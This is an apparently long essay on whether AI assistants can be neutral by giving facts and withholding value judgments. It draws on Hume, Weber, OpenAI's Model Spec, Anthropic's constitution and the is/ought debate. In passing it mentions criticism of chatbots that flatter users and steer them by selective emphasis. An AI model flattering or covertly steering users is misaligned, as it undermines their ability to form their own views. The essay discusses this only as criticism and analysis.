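# Fact-value separation as a route to neutral AI responses

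## The strategy and how AI companies have written it down

Fact-value separation is a strategy for making an AI assistant neutral by having it give facts and withhold value judgments. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude about topics like abortion and immigration, so the companies that make them have had to decide how the assistants should respond when a user asks for an opinion.

A fact-only answer to an American user who asks "Should taxes on the wealthy be raised?" could start with the top federal income tax rate, which is 37 percent, and the income at which it begins. It could give the richest one percent's share of all income tax and their share of all income. It might then add an official estimate of the revenue from a particular increase, economists' findings on how many rich people moved away when another government raised its rates, and perhaps a poll. All of this may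 be new to the user, but the answer would not say whether taxes should be raised, which is what the user asked. It also would not say that the rich pay too little, or that they have earned what they own.

Each item in such an answer is a descriptive claim, a claim about how things are. Descriptive claims can be false, so "Rents rose 5%" is one even if rents fell. A value judgment is a claim that something is good, bad, right or wrong, or that somebody ought to do it. The verdict is the overall value judgment that a user asks for, in this case on whether the government should raise the tax.

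These definitions still let an assistant talk about values. It can say "Most Democrats consider the tax system unfair" because this is a descriptive claim about what Democrats think, not a judgment of the tax system. It can also give some conditional advice, such as "If revenue is your only aim, stop raising the rate at the point where receipts begin to fall." This states a fact about receipts in the form of a recommendation, and the user can still reject the aim.

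The strategy concerns what an assistant does by default, when nobody has given it other instructions. Most assistants will write a rousing speech in favour of higher taxes if a user asks for one. The default matters for the much larger group of users who just ask about higher taxes.

### Hume's remark and Weber's lecture hall

The idea that facts and values should be kept separate dates back at least to 1740, when the Scottish philosopher David Hume published the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complained that moral writers reason for a while about what "is" or "is not" true of God or human affairs, then switch without notice to what "ought" or "ought not" to be. He thought that "ought" expressed a new relation, and that writers who make this switch should explain how the second kind of statement follows from the first. Philosophers still argue about how wide the gap is,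 but the practical lesson for an assistant is modest. Figures about tax revenue do not by themselves imply that a tax should be raised. That conclusion also requires a judgment that the things the revenue would buy are worth the cost, and an assistant that gives only the figures leaves that judgment to the user.

The German sociologist Max Weber made the distinction a professional rule. His doctrine of value-freedom (*Wertfreiheit*) holds that scholars should state and explain facts without presenting their own value judgments as results of science. The best-known version is in "Science as a Vocation", a lecture he gave to students in Munich in 1917, which applies the doctrine to teaching. Weber told the students that taking a stand at a political meeting about democracy is "one's damned duty". In the lecture hall, he said, the same person should explain the forms of democracy, how each works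 and what its consequences are, and compare them with undemocratic forms, until students can find the point from which to take a stand based on their own ideals.

Weber's reasoning was partly about power. Students must attend for the sake of their careers, they sit in silence, and nobody is there to contradict the professor. A chatbot's user can argue back or close the window at any time, but Weber's other worry still applies to AI assistants, because no third party is in the conversation to object.

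Weber's deeper reason was his view that ultimate values conflict and that no scientific procedure can settle the conflict. On this view, a professor who argues for a verdict "scientifically" claims an authority that science does not have. Weber conceded that his own rule had the same limit, since nobody can demonstrate scientifically what a teacher's duty is. Value-freedom therefore rests on a value judgment about teaching. Similarly, any company that builds a neutral assistant makes a value judgment about what is good for users when it decides to withhold verdicts.

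In Weber's account, a teacher can offer much more than statistics without making value judgments. The teacher can make students face "inconvenient" facts, Weber's term for facts that embarrass their own party. The teacher can also explain which means would achieve the students' goals and what side effects they would have to accept, and show which ultimate commitments a practical position fits and which it contradicts. Someone who wants less inequality, for example, could learn which taxes reduce it and how those taxes might harm other things they care about.

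Weber also held that values decide which facts are worth studying, an idea he had developed in earlier essays as value relevance (*Wertbeziehung*). He told the students that every science rests on the assumption that its results are worth knowing, which no science can prove. Doctors assume that they should preserve life and reduce suffering, but medicine cannot determine whether a given life is worth living. Legal scholars can work out what a legal rule implies, but not whether there should be law. Value-freedom therefore limits what scholars may assert, but their values still influence what they study. An answer on taxes that covers the emigration of millionaires and omits child poverty reflects a view of what matters, even if every figure in it is right.

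Weber's other, sharper warning was that a true teacher takes care not to impose a political position from the platform, whether openly or by suggestion. In the common English translation, he says that to "let the facts speak for themselves" is "the most unfair way of putting ...". In the German, this remark is an aside explaining what he means by suggestion, and the adjective is *illoyal*, which is closer to "underhand" than to "unjust". So the founder of value-freedom did not believe that a speaker becomes neutral by keeping to facts. If a professor arranges true facts so that only one conclusion seems possible, students receive his verdict without being told it is his, which makes it harder to disagree with than if he had announced it.

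### The rule in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a long document, the Model Spec, on how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that AI systems have become so capable and widespread that the public needs a clear framework for their behaviour. OpenAI released the first edition in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. The October 27 edition of the *Model Spec* (2025) contains the most detailed statement of fact-value separation that any AI company has published, under the heading "Assume an objective point of view" in a group of rules titled "Seek the truth together".

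The objective point of view is a default, and OpenAI gives each of its rules a level of authority that determines who can override it. Nobody can override a "root" rule from within a conversation, and OpenAI controls the "system" rules. Developers, the outside firms that build products on OpenAI's models, can change "developer" rules. A user or developer can override a "user" rule by explicitly saying so. Even a hint can override a "guideline", so a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. OpenAI placed the objective point of view at the user level, so a user or developer has to ask explicitly to turn it off.

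How the model should respond then depends on the kind of question. For factual questions, OpenAI gives the example "Is the Earth flat?" and wants the model to present evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. The model is not meant to balance the two sides, and OpenAI regards its answer as objective even though it rejects the flat-Earth view.

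If a user likes anchovy ice cream and asks what the assistant thinks, the assistant should chat casually and respect the user's taste. OpenAI treats some questions with a political aspect in much the same way. When a user asks whether it is okay to celebrate Independence Day, the approved reply begins with "Absolutely!" and talks about honouring history and enjoying time with family. The reply marked as a violation also allows for celebration, but it dwells on the nation's failings and the work that remains, and OpenAI objects that it implies a correct way to celebrate. Both replies contain value judgments, but the user is likely to welcome those in the approved one.

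Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should answer moral questions such as "Should euthanasia be legal?" by describing laws, social norms and the views of different cultures, without taking a stance. The exception is fundamental human rights violations such as slavery and genocide, which the assistant should plainly call wrong. In role-play and creative writing, the assistant should drop the objective point of view and play along.

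The remaining instructions cover how to write an objective answer when the topic calls for one. OpenAI tells the model to avoid "subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". For example, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. The good answer describes a traditional council of elders, explains why many communities value it, and reports that some of its rulings have been criticized for departing from national law or human rights standards. The bad answer declares that modern courts should probably replace jirgas. The two answers hardly conflict on the facts, but the bad one adds the assistant's own unrequested verdict instead of attributing praise and criticism to others.

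Where people hold several views, the assistant should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention in proportion to the views' "level of acceptance and evidential support". This instruction is hard to follow when a popular belief has little evidence behind it or a well-supported finding is unpopular, because it includes no rule for weighing acceptance against support.

The tax question is one of the worked examples, in nearly the same words as above. OpenAI's approved answer starts with the case for an increase: money for healthcare, education and infrastructure, a better quality of life for people on lower incomes, and, some proponents believe, fairness, since richer people can usually afford to contribute more. It then gives the case against, which is that higher taxes may discourage investment and innovation and slow growth, and that the rich may move their wealth abroad.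 It ends without a verdict, describing tax rates as a matter of balancing revenue, economic effects and a society's values on fairness and efficiency.

The answer also summarizes the two arguments without citing any numbers or studies. The assistant states the benefits to public services in its own voice, using "can", but it states the costs with "may" and "could" and attributes some of them to opponents. This wording favors the benefits, while the case against comes last and is slightly longer. The answer is hardly propaganda, and the two tilts may well cancel out. But OpenAI chose to publish it as a model of balance, and a reader from either side could object to how it is written.

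Some neighbouring rules cover steering by means other than open opinion. Under the heading "Don't have an agenda", OpenAI forbids the assistant to steer users toward ends of its own, and counts "concealment of relevant facts" and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" as forms of steering. Refusing to discuss a controversial subject also counts, because silence in effect supports the status quo. The rule against lying extends to withholding information that would materially change what the user understands. One worked example applies this thinking to a harmless question, whether to adopt a dog from a shelter or buy one from a breeder. The bad answer says that many consider adoption the better choice because it means fewer animals in shelters, reduces demand for breeding and supports community organisations. These reasons are plausible and mostly descriptive, but they all favour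 adoption, and OpenAI marks the answer down for a moralistic tone that might alienate people with good reasons to go to a breeder.

The default also has broad exceptions. If a user asks the assistant to argue that cities should limit buildings to three storeys, it should write the argument. A developer can instruct it to answer as somebody who opposes affirmative action, and it should then begin its reply to "Do you believe in affirmative action?" with "No." OpenAI admits that the user may not know the developer has changed the default. In ChatGPT, where people expect objectivity, outside parties may not customise the assistant in ways that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

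OpenAI concedes that the principle may be controversial, since it means staying neutral on matters that some people consider plainly wrong. It justifies this by saying that an assistant exists to "assist humanity, not to shape it".

### The revision of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI issued a new edition of the Model Spec, organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the change as a response to models that take more consequential actions and so need to understand human intentions and values well enough to judge soundly when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the old and new headings in a table. In that table, "Seek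 the truth together" is no longer a main heading, and "Be honest and transparent" appears in its row. The new edition keeps the five levels of authority.

According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance so that the model can adapt its manner to what people prefer, but kept a few stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but they have to ask explicitly, and the model should not infer the request from a guess about what they would like to hear. Constantin (2026) gives the same account in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* and connects the point with growing criticism of chatbots that flatter their users.

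The ban on guessing is probably not new in substance, because a user-level rule in the 2025 edition already gave way only to explicit instructions. But the rules around it have changed. Style now follows the user's inferred preferences and perspective does not, so the model has to tell the two apart, even though ordinary word choices can affect both. In an answer on taxes, the choice between "the wealthy", "high earners" and "the rich" changes the tone and can also slightly favor one side.

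The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the two editions and finds the new one philosophically and practically similar to the old. He quotes new passages that bear on the reasons for withholding verdicts. In them, OpenAI writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the user's and risks paternalism. The model may point out consequences that the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it should leave the decision to the user. This is close to what Weber allowed his teachers. Mowshowitz also complains that several principles already dictate the answers to many of the new examples, so readers learn little from them about hard cases.

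OpenAI states in both editions that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution and the American government's terms

Anthropic covers the same ground in its constitution for Claude. The version published in January 2026 mostly describes the character and values that the company hopes the model will have. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's Spec consists of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution rests on character and virtue, and he thinks the Spec's 2026 revision widened the difference.

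The two companies still take similar approaches to political questions. Anthropic compares Claude's position with that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve a divided public and are expected to be fair and professionally reticent. By default Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral rather than loaded wording, and generally not volunteer its opinions on the most heated issues. It should also be able to make the strongest case for a position it does not hold, in terms that the position's supporters would recognise. The reticence is mainly for questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Anthropic wants Claude to speak plainly even if some people dislike the answer, and it rules out false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported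 when they are not.

A user who presses Claude for its view may be told that it has one and prefers not to share it. By contrast, one of the approved replies to the question about affirmative action in OpenAI's 2025 Spec has the assistant say that it has no opinions on the subject. Anthropic's approach resembles the neutrality of a civil servant, who has opinions but keeps them private at work. The OpenAI reply makes a stronger claim, which is harder to defend for a system that has learned from billions of human opinions.

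The United States government has its own version of the strategy. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the AI systems that federal agencies buy. According to Briefly's *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the order bars "woke" AI from federal contracts and requires "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking". Under the order, a truth-seeking language model answers factual questions truthfully, puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An ideologically neutral model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its output unless the user has prompted those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White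 House budget office told agencies how to write these principles into their contracts.

The order's two requirements, truth on facts and abstention on values, apply fact-value separation to procurement. It exempts judgments that the user prompts, much as OpenAI's rules let a user ask for one side. Vendors can meet the order's demand for openness by disclosing documents such as their specifications, which gives companies another reason to publish them. But the order also shows how hard it is to define neutrality without taking sides, because its example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Supporters of such programmes would call that choice partisan, while supporters of the order would say it corrects a bias that developers introduced.

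### Why the strategy appeals

Fact-value separation is simple enough for a company to state in a sentence and for an engineer to turn into training examples. Users are already familiar with it from encyclopedias and civil servants.

The strategy also looks checkable, because anyone can compare a figure with its source and search an answer for words like "should" and "unfair". Companies run tests along these lines. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes test prompts, produced partly by models and partly by human experts, that the company used to measure how well its systems followed the Spec. It reports a significant improvement over the company's best system of the previous May. Briefly reports that OpenAI tested for political bias with about 500 questions drawn from American party platforms and "culturally salient issues", with five political versions of each topic, some of them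 emotionally provocative. The substance of the answer should not change with the slant of the question.

The strongest argument for this strategy is that it leaves the conclusion to the user. OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". The 2026 edition also commits to respecting people's freedom to form their own views, according to 林 (2026), whose *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* describes it for Taiwanese readers. The argument is stronger for AI than it was for Weber's professors because of scale. A lecturer with a political mission reaches a few hundred students a year, and those students have other lecturers. One language model talks with hundreds of millions of people, and any bias it had would affect every conversation in the same direction.

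The strategy also serves OpenAI's interests. The company's 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its opening goals. A company that sells to both parties' voters, and to a government that writes neutrality into contracts, has little to gain from a chatbot that takes a position on the top rate of tax.

The appeal depends heavily on the second point, that the facts in an answer are open to inspection. But an inspector who checks each sentence learns only whether it is true, not whether someone equally honest would have written ten different true sentences. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that accuracy cannot be enough, since there are many ways to deceive people using only true facts. Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley, would rather test an answer on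 its readers. He considers an answer to a controversial question neutral if as many people as possible on each side say that it fairly includes their perspective, and if the same percentage of each side approves. He calls this maximum equal approval. The test catches a slanted selection of facts, which a fact-checker would miss. It is also slower and more expensive, because somebody has to find the people and ask them, and it makes neutrality depend on what the two sides think is fair.

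Whether the cheaper strategy can be made to work depends on what happens between the question and the answer. An assistant that means to give only facts still has to take six steps, and values can enter at each of them:

1. Sorting the question. The assistant must decide whether the user wants a fact, a value judgment or some of both. "Do the rich pay their fair share?" has the grammar of a factual question.
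2. Deciding what is established. Economists disagree about how strongly high earners respond to tax rates, and somebody has to judge when the evidence is good enough to state a finding flatly.
3. Choosing words. "Tax relief" and "tax cut" can refer to the same law.
4. Choosing facts. Of the thousands of true statements about taxation, an answer has room for perhaps ten.
5. Framing them. The same increase is two percentage points on the rate or several thousand dollars on the bill, and one of the two figures has to come first.
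6. Leaving out the verdict. The assistant stops before "yes" or "no", and must recognise the questions on which stopping there would be a mistake.

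## Sorting a question into fact and value

An assistant that withholds value judgments has to recognise them first, and questions like the one about the rich and their fair share show that grammar is a poor guide. Philosophers since Hume have looked for a better one, and much of their work addresses the narrower question of whether facts alone can ever prove a value judgment.

### From "is" to "ought"

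Hume's Law is the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail normative conclusions, as the logician Gillian Russell defines it in *How to Prove Hume's Law*. "Normative" here covers what this report calls value judgments. Premises entail a conclusion if it is impossible for all of them to be true and the conclusion false.

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, shows why the law seems plausible by imagining a believer who reasons that he ought to do something because God commands it. The conclusion does not follow until he adds "If God commands it, I ought to do it", which is already a moral principle. An argument from revenue figures to the conclusion that taxes should rise is missing the same kind of premise.

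If Hume's Law holds, a user can accept every fact in an answer and still reach either verdict without contradicting herself. Otherwise, some purely factual answers would commit her to a verdict, so an assistant could not stay neutral just by sticking to facts.

The most famous attack on the law came from Arthur Prior, a New Zealand logician who had defended it in a 1949 book and changed his mind in a 1960 article. His argument starts with a descriptive sentence T, "Tea-drinking is common in England", and a value judgment S, "All New Zealanders ought to be shot". Prior then asks about the sentence "T or S", which is true if at least one of the two is true.

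An "or" sentence is true whenever one of its parts is true, so T entails "T or S". If "T or S" is a value judgment, then a descriptive premise entails a value judgment. If "T or S" is descriptive, we can combine it with "Tea-drinking is not common in England", which is also descriptive. Together they entail the value judgment S, since at least one of T and S is true and T is false. Hume's Law fails in both cases, as long as every sentence is either descriptive or a value judgment and the denial of a descriptive claim is also descriptive.

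Pigden answers that in the step from T to "T or S", any grammatical substitute could replace "ought" and the inference would still be valid. T also entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", which gives us no information about hedgehogs. Pigden proves that in standard logic, a predicate missing from the premises can appear in a valid conclusion only if it is replaceable in this way. The step from "T or S" and "not T" to S is no exception, because "ought" is already in the premises. Pigden calls the result "demonstrable but unexciting" because it applies to "hedgehogs" as much as to "ought", so it doesn't show that ethics is special.

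Russell thinks this proof covers too little, because it leaves out logics with special symbols for "ought", "must" and "can". Her own test is to hold the facts fixed and change the norms. She models a situation as a set of possible worlds, one of them actual, and marks some as "superb". "It ought to be that p" is true if p holds in every superb world. Changing the norms means marking different worlds as superb and leaving everything else the same. A sentence is normative if some such change can turn it from true to false.

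Russell then proves a limited version of Hume's Law, in which descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if the conclusion stays true under every choice of norms whenever the premises are true. "T or S" is normative on this definition, because its truth depends on the norms in a world where few English people drink tea. T does entail "T or S", but when T is true, "T or S" is true whatever the norms are, so someone who accepts it need not hold any particular view about shooting anyone. In the other half of Prior's argument, the premises already include a normative sentence.

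The exception in Russell's version also deals with a counterexample that George Mavrodes published in 1964. Many philosophers believe that "ought" implies "can". If they are right, the factual claim "Nobody can do this" entails that nobody has an obligation to do it. Russell accepts the inference, since no change of norms can make the impossible obligatory. So if an assistant tells a user that a city cannot build 50,000 homes by next year, it also rules out the verdict that the city ought to build them. Politicians often say "can't" when they mean they are unwilling to do what it would take, and an assistant that repeats the word as a fact also passes on their judgment.

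Hume's law is still in dispute. Russell lists eighteen defences of it in some form and thirteen rejections, with Prior and Elizabeth Anscombe on both lists. Russell extended this work in a 2023 book, *Barriers to entailment*, which Pigden (2025) called "brilliant". Its abstract describes the law as highly controversial. But neither Prior's counterexample about tea nor Mavrodes's about impossible duties would let anyone derive a positive verdict on taxes from tax data, which is the case that matters for a neutral assistant.

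### Searle's promise

John Searle's counterexample is more worrying, because its conclusion tells somebody to do something. Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, starts with a man called Jones talking to a man called Smith:

1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones has therefore promised to pay.
3. By promising, he has taken on an obligation.
4. He is now under that obligation.
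5. He ought to pay Smith.

Searle fills the gaps with premises that he considers free of value judgments. Saying those words counts as promising under certain factual conditions, for example that Jones speaks English, means what he says and is not acting in a play. It is true by definition that a promise is the acceptance of an obligation, and that people ought, other things being equal, to do what they are obligated to do.

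Searle argues that "other things being equal" calls for a value judgment only when somebody has an actual reason why Jones should not pay, because otherwise there is nothing to weigh. He adds that a critic who still thinks the phrase brings in a value judgment can move it into the conclusion, since "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought" statement.

Antony Flew gave the standard reply the same year in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"* (1964), which locates the value judgment in the word "promise". If an observer reports only that Jones did what people in his society call promising, nothing follows about what Jones ought to do. But someone who says without reservation that Jones promised has accepted the institution of promising, including its rule that people should keep their word. Flew compares "promise" to "infidel". Anyone can check whether a man meets the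 factual conditions for being called an infidel, but a speaker who calls him one, rather than just reporting that others do, accepts a view of what people ought to believe.

Searle had foreseen this objection. He granted that one could read the whole derivation as a report on what the locals say, but argued that this does not make the ordinary reading invalid. He is right, but this does not refute Flew's claim that the ordinary reading includes a commitment which the report lacks, and that the "ought" comes from that commitment. Searle could answer that using a word with its normal meaning is not a moral decision, and this is roughly where the argument stops.

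An assistant can take Flew's advice without deciding who won the debate. Hardly anybody rejects the institution of promising, so the assistant can safely say "Your landlord promised to fix the heating." But if it says "The country owes its creditors $40 billion", some citizens may reply that a dictator borrowed the money and they owe nothing. The assistant can instead say that the country's contracts require it to pay $40 billion, which both sides can accept.

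### Putnam's distinction without a dichotomy

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam accepts a distinction between facts and values but rejects a dichotomy. In his view, people can separate ethical judgments from other judgments when they have a reason to, much as they can separate chemical claims from other claims, and some sentences may fit neither group or both. A dichotomy, as he uses the term, would divide every meaningful sentence into either objective truth or mere subjective preference beyond the reach of reason.

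Putnam argues that facts and values are entangled. He points to words such as "cruel", which describe and evaluate at once, and to how scientists choose between theories. Any set of observations fits more than one theory, so scientists also ask whether a theory is coherent, simple and plausible. These are value judgments of a kind, because they concern which theory is better to believe. Putnam's example is Einstein's theory of gravity and a rival that Alfred North Whitehead published in 1922. Both theories predicted the bending of light by gravity and the odd orbit of Mercury. Physicists accepted Einstein's and rejected Whitehead's some fifty years before anyone thought of an observation that could decide between them.

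The obvious reply is that simplicity and coherence are epistemic values, which concern what to believe, and have little to do with moral values such as fairness. Scientists prefer coherent theories because coherence helps them find the truth, but people don't prefer fair taxes for that reason.

Putnam agrees that the two kinds of value differ, but argues that we cannot step outside our epistemic values to check that they lead to truth. Someone who points to the past success of simple theories has to use coherence and simplicity to decide which records to trust and which explanation of that success is best, so the justification is circular. If we still regard judgments of coherence and simplicity as objective, then being a value judgment can't be enough to make something subjective.

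I think Putnam's answer succeeds against the dichotomy and does little damage to the practice of withholding verdicts.

Putnam's argument shows that an assistant cannot withhold every kind of value judgment, though it does not imply that the figure for last year's tax receipts contains a view about fairness. An assistant makes an epistemic value judgment when it tells a user that the evidence for a round Earth is strong, or that one source is more reliable than another, and it would be useless if it stopped. The strategy therefore has to be limited to withholding moral and political judgments. A company that adopts it also needs a better reason than "values are only opinions", since Putnam argues against that idea.

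### What an assistant withholds when it withholds a moral claim

Even a proof of Hume's Law would leave open whether value judgments are facts. As Pigden points out, no conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention them, yet there are facts about hedgehogs. Whether there are moral facts is a question for metaethics, which studies what moral claims are, and the answer affects what an assistant is doing when it stays silent about values.

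According to moral realism, some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, "Slavery is wrong" states a fact, just as "Slavery was legal in Georgia in 1850" does. An assistant that gives the legal history but omits the wrongness has withheld a fact, perhaps the most important one. A realist could still defend an assistant's silence on harder questions. Even if there is a true answer about euthanasia, a language model may not know it, and a company may think it wrong to influence millions of people on a matter where its model could be mistaken. But this argument for caution would apply equally to a disputed claim in medicine.

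Some realists are also naturalists, who believe that moral facts are natural facts, the kind that science studies. *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy* explains why this threatens the gap between "is" and "ought". If naturalism is right, some natural fact makes each substantial moral truth true. A sentence that reports the natural fact cannot be true while the moral claim is false, so it entails the moral claim. The paper concedes that this argument makes counterexamples to the gap plausible but does not produce one.

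Pigden thinks naturalists can still accept a logical gap between fact and value. If a glass contains H₂O, it must contain water, but the second claim doesn't follow logically from the first without the extra premise that water is H₂O. In the same way, a naturalist needs a premise that identifies goodness with some natural property, and Pigden counts that premise as moral. A user might therefore know all the natural facts about a tax, including those that make it just or unjust, and still be unable to tell which it is.

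According to expressivism, somebody who says "Slavery is wrong" expresses an attitude such as disapproval and does not describe a moral property of slavery. The fact-value distinction is then between two states of mind, believing that something is so and being for or against it, and an assistant that withholds its verdict leaves out no fact. This suits fact-value separation but makes the exceptions harder to explain. If OpenAI's model calls genocide wrong, an expressivist can't justify the exception by saying that this moral claim, unlike others, reports a fact. The expressivist has to justify it by how important the attitude is and how widely people share it.

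Expressivism also undermines the test of asking whether a sentence can be true or false. Many expressivists will say "It is true that slavery is wrong", because they think that adding "it is true that" only repeats the judgment. If they are right, the test does not separate facts from values.

### A line that people can use

A company may not need philosophers to settle metaethics before it releases a chatbot, because an assistant can sort claims by how people would settle a disagreement about them. Two people who disagree about how many millionaires left a country after a tax rise could check the migration records. If they agree about the records and still disagree about whether the tax was worth it, they probably disagree about what matters. A moral realist will say that one of them is wrong and an expressivist will say that their attitudes clash, but both can see that more records won't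 resolve the disagreement.

Flew would not have found a line of this sort strange. He stressed that people have to draw the distinction between "is" and "ought" and insist on it, often against their habits, since it is not ready-made in every sentence.

The easiest way to separate fact from value is to list the value words, such as "good", "ought" and "unfair", and search for them. Russell points out that some proofs of Hume's Law depend on such a list, and that the two sides are often arguing about which words belong on it. Searching for listed words also leads to obvious mistakes. It would flag "The train should arrive at six" as a value claim because of the word "should", although the sentence is only a prediction. It would probably also miss the value judgment in "He is no gentleman".

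Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made a more careful attempt in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how conversations with AI might weaken people's control over their own beliefs and choices. They analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. They wanted to measure distorted beliefs about reality separately from value judgments that users had handed over to the AI, so they had to tell a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, how to distinguish the two.

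Under the classifier's instructions, "You're burned out" is a factual claim about the user's state, and "You deserve better treatment" is a normative judgment. One test is whether the AI is asserting something about the user's situation "that could be true or false". The other is whether the claim concerns what is or what ought to be. Claims about hidden mental states count as factual, so "She definitely wants you" is a possible distortion of reality even though the subject is romantic. The classifier can put a question such as "Should I do X?" under more than one heading.

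The rule works well on the two main examples. A doctor could check someone for signs of burnout, such as exhaustion and poor concentration, but no examination would reveal what treatment a person deserves. The rule works less well on judgments of character. "You're a narcissist" counts as factual, because narcissism is a psychological condition, while "You're selfish" counts as normative. An assistant following the rule could therefore call a user a narcissist if the evidence were good enough, but never selfish, even though most people would find "narcissist" more insulting. Sharma and colleagues depart from the rule themselves when they describe their results, listing "narcissistic" with "toxic" and "abusive" among the labels that AI assistants use when they act as moral arbiters.

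Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. The scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so a rating of "mild" is within one level of every rating except "severe". The figure also measures agreement on how serious a distortion was, not how often people would agree with the model on whether a sentence is factual or normative.

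### Three sentences near the line

Some sentences that an assistant might well write to a user show where the rule bends.

"You can't afford to quit your job" can contain a value judgment, even though it sounds like a factual claim about the user's situation. It usually means either that the user's savings would run out or that leaving isn't worth the lost income, which depends on how much the user hates the job. The wording also makes quitting sound impossible, when the user could quit tomorrow. "Your savings would cover your rent for four months" states the fact and lets the user decide whether leaving is worth the lost income.

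The two tests give different results for the sentence "The accident was your fault." A police report could show that the user ran a red light, and a court could find the user liable, so the claim looks like one that evidence can settle. But "fault" also means blame, and somebody who ran the light while rushing a child to hospital may have caused the accident without deserving much blame. Under the rule, it is best to count the sentence as both factual and normative. An assistant writing its own sentence does not have to classify an existing one, so it can do better by saying who ran the light and what the law provides.

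"You broke your promise to your brother" is a factual statement by both tests. The user said one thing and did another, and there may be a text message to prove it. But if Searle is right, it follows that the user failed to do something he ought to have done, other things being equal. Even if Flew is right, most users accept the institution of promising and will hear a reproach. No rewording can remove the reproach without hiding what happened. If the user asks, the assistant should probably just say it, so the rule gives the right answer here even though the answer's effect is not neutral.

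In two of the three cases, the assistant could separate the fact from the judgment. The same approach helps with users' questions. "Do the rich pay their fair share?" contains a question about how much they pay, which the assistant can answer, and one about how much would be fair, which it can say depends on the user's values. The distinction only needs to be clear enough for the assistant to notice that a sentence has both parts, even if not every sentence can be classified as one or the other.

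### Learning both from the same text

A language model may also be unable to keep fact and value separate. It learns by predicting the next words in billions of human texts, which mix their writers' knowledge with their values. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that models absorb both together and do not separate them in their answers.

Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, argues that values guide a model's answer in the background even when nobody has mentioned them. His main aim is to show that a highly intelligent AI with absurd goals, such as turning the world into paperclips, is unrealistic, but his argument also applies to fact-value separation. He estimates that a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many for any computer to examine. A model avoids this search by going straight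 to continuations that its training makes plausible, and what is plausible depends on what human writers found relevant and acceptable. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly continue with something like "morally wrong", because that is how people write.

This argument relies on how models work and an invented example, not on an experiment testing their answers. It is most convincing where nearly all writers agree, as they do that killing the innocent is wrong. On taxes or abortion, the training texts contain opposing values, and Heylighen observes that a model's answer on a controversial issue typically lists several perspectives. Learning facts and values from the same source also does not make them inseparable. Civil servants, for example, learned both from their parents, and some can still brief a minister they voted against.

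After a model has learned to predict text, further training can also change what it says. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Heylighen describes this method, along with written constitutions and guardrails that make a model refuse some requests, and notes that developers can retrain a model that keeps making the same mistake. If developers can train a model not to give bomb-making instructions, they can presumably train it not to say whether a tax should rise.

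That reply is strong for verdicts, which raters can see and mark down, but weaker for judgments about which facts are relevant. Raters who compare two answers about a tax will notice if one ends with "so the government should raise it". They are less likely to notice that both answers mention growth but not child poverty, especially if they would have made the same choice themselves.

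## Deciding which facts are established

Once an assistant has found the factual part of a question, it has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to answer without qualification. Suppose a user asks about raising a state's top tax rate, and the studies lean slightly towards the view that this would drive rich people out. The assistant could say that higher rates drive high earners away, say that they might, or leave the matter out. Some philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the last century that the choice between these options depends on values, even though none of them contains a word like "unfair".

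### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought most earlier arguments for values in science were too weak. Values guide scientists' choice of problems, as Weber had granted, but a defender of value-free science can reply that this choice comes before the science. Scientists also have prejudices, but good scientists try to keep them out of the laboratory. Rudner wanted to find a value judgment that nobody could treat as separate from science in these ways.

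Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments when they accept hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how morally bad a mistake would be. We would demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

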